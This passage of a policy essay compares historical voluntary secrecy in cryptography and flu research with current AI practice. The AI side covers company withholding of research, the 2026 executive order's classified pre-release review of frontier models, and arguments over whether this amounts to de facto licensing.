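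Some researchers submitted their papers, and others refused on principle. The NSA seems to have asked for few changes, and the scheme gradually fell out of use. The scheme probably prevented very little, because the central ideas of modern public cryptography had appeared in print between 1976 and 1978.

Two other cases from the period show how much keeping a secret depends on the number of people who know it. In 1974 IBM engineers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA, and the secret lasted until two Israeli researchers published the same technique around 1990. But because of this secrecy, other people designed ciphers in the 1980s without knowing that they needed to resist the attack.

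In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to it. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who had made no such agreement, and he posted it online.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it.

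Both research teams and the journals delayed publication. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment for 60 days, then extended the pause to a year. But officials couldn't find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Fouchier also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. In March the board looked at revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

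The board delayed the papers by about half a year but ultimately kept nothing secret. Fouchier had described the work at a conference before the board made its request. The restraint was also not entirely voluntary, because the Dutch government insisted that he get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one.

### What AI companies hold back

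AI companies already withhold a lot, mostly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini models look worse than a rival's. Internal review can stop a paper because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

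Companies delay or limit releases too. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because it couldn't recall the weights once they were public. It released the model in August. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the most dangerous hacking functions of Mythos and Astra to approved users.

The cryptography findings that the NSA announced in December 2026 are the closest AI has come to the graphite case. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than the papers Anthropic had just published, had prompted the NSA's warning. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, then signed a statement urging organisations to adopt newer encryption, according to the Associated Press's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The head of Cloudflare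 said his company had been briefed and called it "a big deal", but said he couldn't give all the details yet.

This seems a sensible way to divide the information, because a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works. It also shows that companies will sometimes keep quiet about a discovery that would have brought them considerable prestige. But the arrangement became public only weeks ago, and nobody outside it can tell whether it has prevented anything. Other laboratories also learn from the warning that AI can find such weaknesses, which gives them a reason to look. According to Cornelißen's summary of the New York Times report, the NSA has itself spent months using AI to test encryption standards and keeps the results secret.

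### Executive Order 14409

The government's own voluntary scheme is based on the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR called the signed order a workable starting point.

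*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviews. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which benchmark results make a model a "covered frontier model". Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. They can also help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a covered model to protect critical infrastructure.

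Under the order, the government's review period of up to 30 days comes before a company releases a model to partners, though people often describe it as a wait before public release. A company that wanted to give a model to banks on 1 October could give the NSA access on 1 September. The order sets no date for public release. Officials who examine the model must follow rules on confidentiality and on protecting the company's intellectual property.

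The order also includes a provision that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This provision limits only what that section authorises, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

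WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control over when to release a model. But the law firm expected the terms to appear in government purchasing standards and contracts, where companies would have less choice. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short. It added that federal systems holding the details of many models would be a target for hackers.

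### The framework that nobody has published

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. Constantin reported that it had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself. It still declined to release the text. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the administration to publish the framework, according to Stan, and several senators had sent it questions.

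Since then the administration has put more emphasis on companies policing themselves. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls and audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't seem to apply to the wider industry. CNA reports that the companies told officials at a meeting on 3 December that they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the report around the start of February 2027. None of this replaces the June framework, whose text doesn't seem to have been published by early December.

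### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that a licensing system now exists in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created it but thinks that several together did, including the June export order against Anthropic and the request to limit GPT-5.6. After that request, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and a company that waits for such approval is acting as if it needs a licence.

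Conner's larger worry is favouritism. He writes that without public rules, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the Democrats. But he wants Congress to allow temporary government restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

His description fits the events of June and July well, but it fits the framework less well, because outsiders haven't read the framework and know of no company that suffered for ignoring it. Licensing also normally covers everyone who does the regulated activity, whereas this scheme reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Still, a large company planning a release probably has to treat a request as close to an order as long as the Commerce Department can send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

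Defenders of the secrecy say the review is mainly about cyber operations. Semafor's columnist argues that its real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help it attack foreign networks and defend its own. The columnist adds that nobody would publish such knowledge. Hickok accepts the case for a secret test but compares the scheme with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the criteria are public and courts or independent experts can eventually review the records.

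The defence is convincing for the test questions and the exact threshold, but weak for the rest. A description of who must be told about a model, how long a review takes and how a company can object wouldn't help anyone break into a network. The White House hasn't classified the framework, so national security doesn't seem to be the reason it hasn't been published.

### When voluntary secrecy lasts

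The older cases suggest that voluntary secrecy lasts when few people have the knowledge and those people fear the same thing, gain little from disclosure, and trust the reviewer. In AI, these conditions hold for only some information.

The number of people who must agree to keep a secret depends on what the secret is. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so they could plausibly agree to guard weights or hold back a hacking function. A flaw in an encryption standard may also have only a few discoverers at first. But thousands of researchers in several countries work on training methods, and any one of them could defeat voluntary secrecy by publishing, as Frédéric Joliot did with fission research in 1939. Chinese laboratories that publish their methods have no reason to join an American agreement.

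Many of Szilard's colleagues were refugees from fascist Europe and needed little persuading that a German bomb would be a disaster. AI companies seem to share a fear of broken encryption, which would hurt every business, including their own. They agree much less about whether publishing a better training method is dangerous. Flu researchers faced a similar disagreement in 2012, when experts who had read the same papers split 12 to 6.

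Breit's committee kept each paper's original date, so physicists who stayed silent didn't lose credit and had less to gain by defecting. AI companies need little encouragement to keep training methods secret, because secrecy serves their commercial interest, but delaying a product is expensive. A full 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the 49-day median gap between one leading company's releases in early 2026. A company can reduce the loss by doing other preparation during the review, but a rival that skips the review may still reach customers first. Companies that make open-weight models win users by releasing weights that other companies withhold.

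Trust in the reviewer is probably the weakest point. Breit was a fellow physicist, whereas cryptographers in 1981 knew the NSA wanted to read the messages their work would protect. The NSA now decides which AI models are covered, and it can use the flaws those models find. It also works for an administration that has fought with Anthropic all year. The 1981 plan at least let an author take a dispute to a panel where the NSA chose only a minority of the members. The government could offer AI companies a similar panel of outside experts, cleared to see the classified test, who could tell a developer whether officials had applied it fairly.
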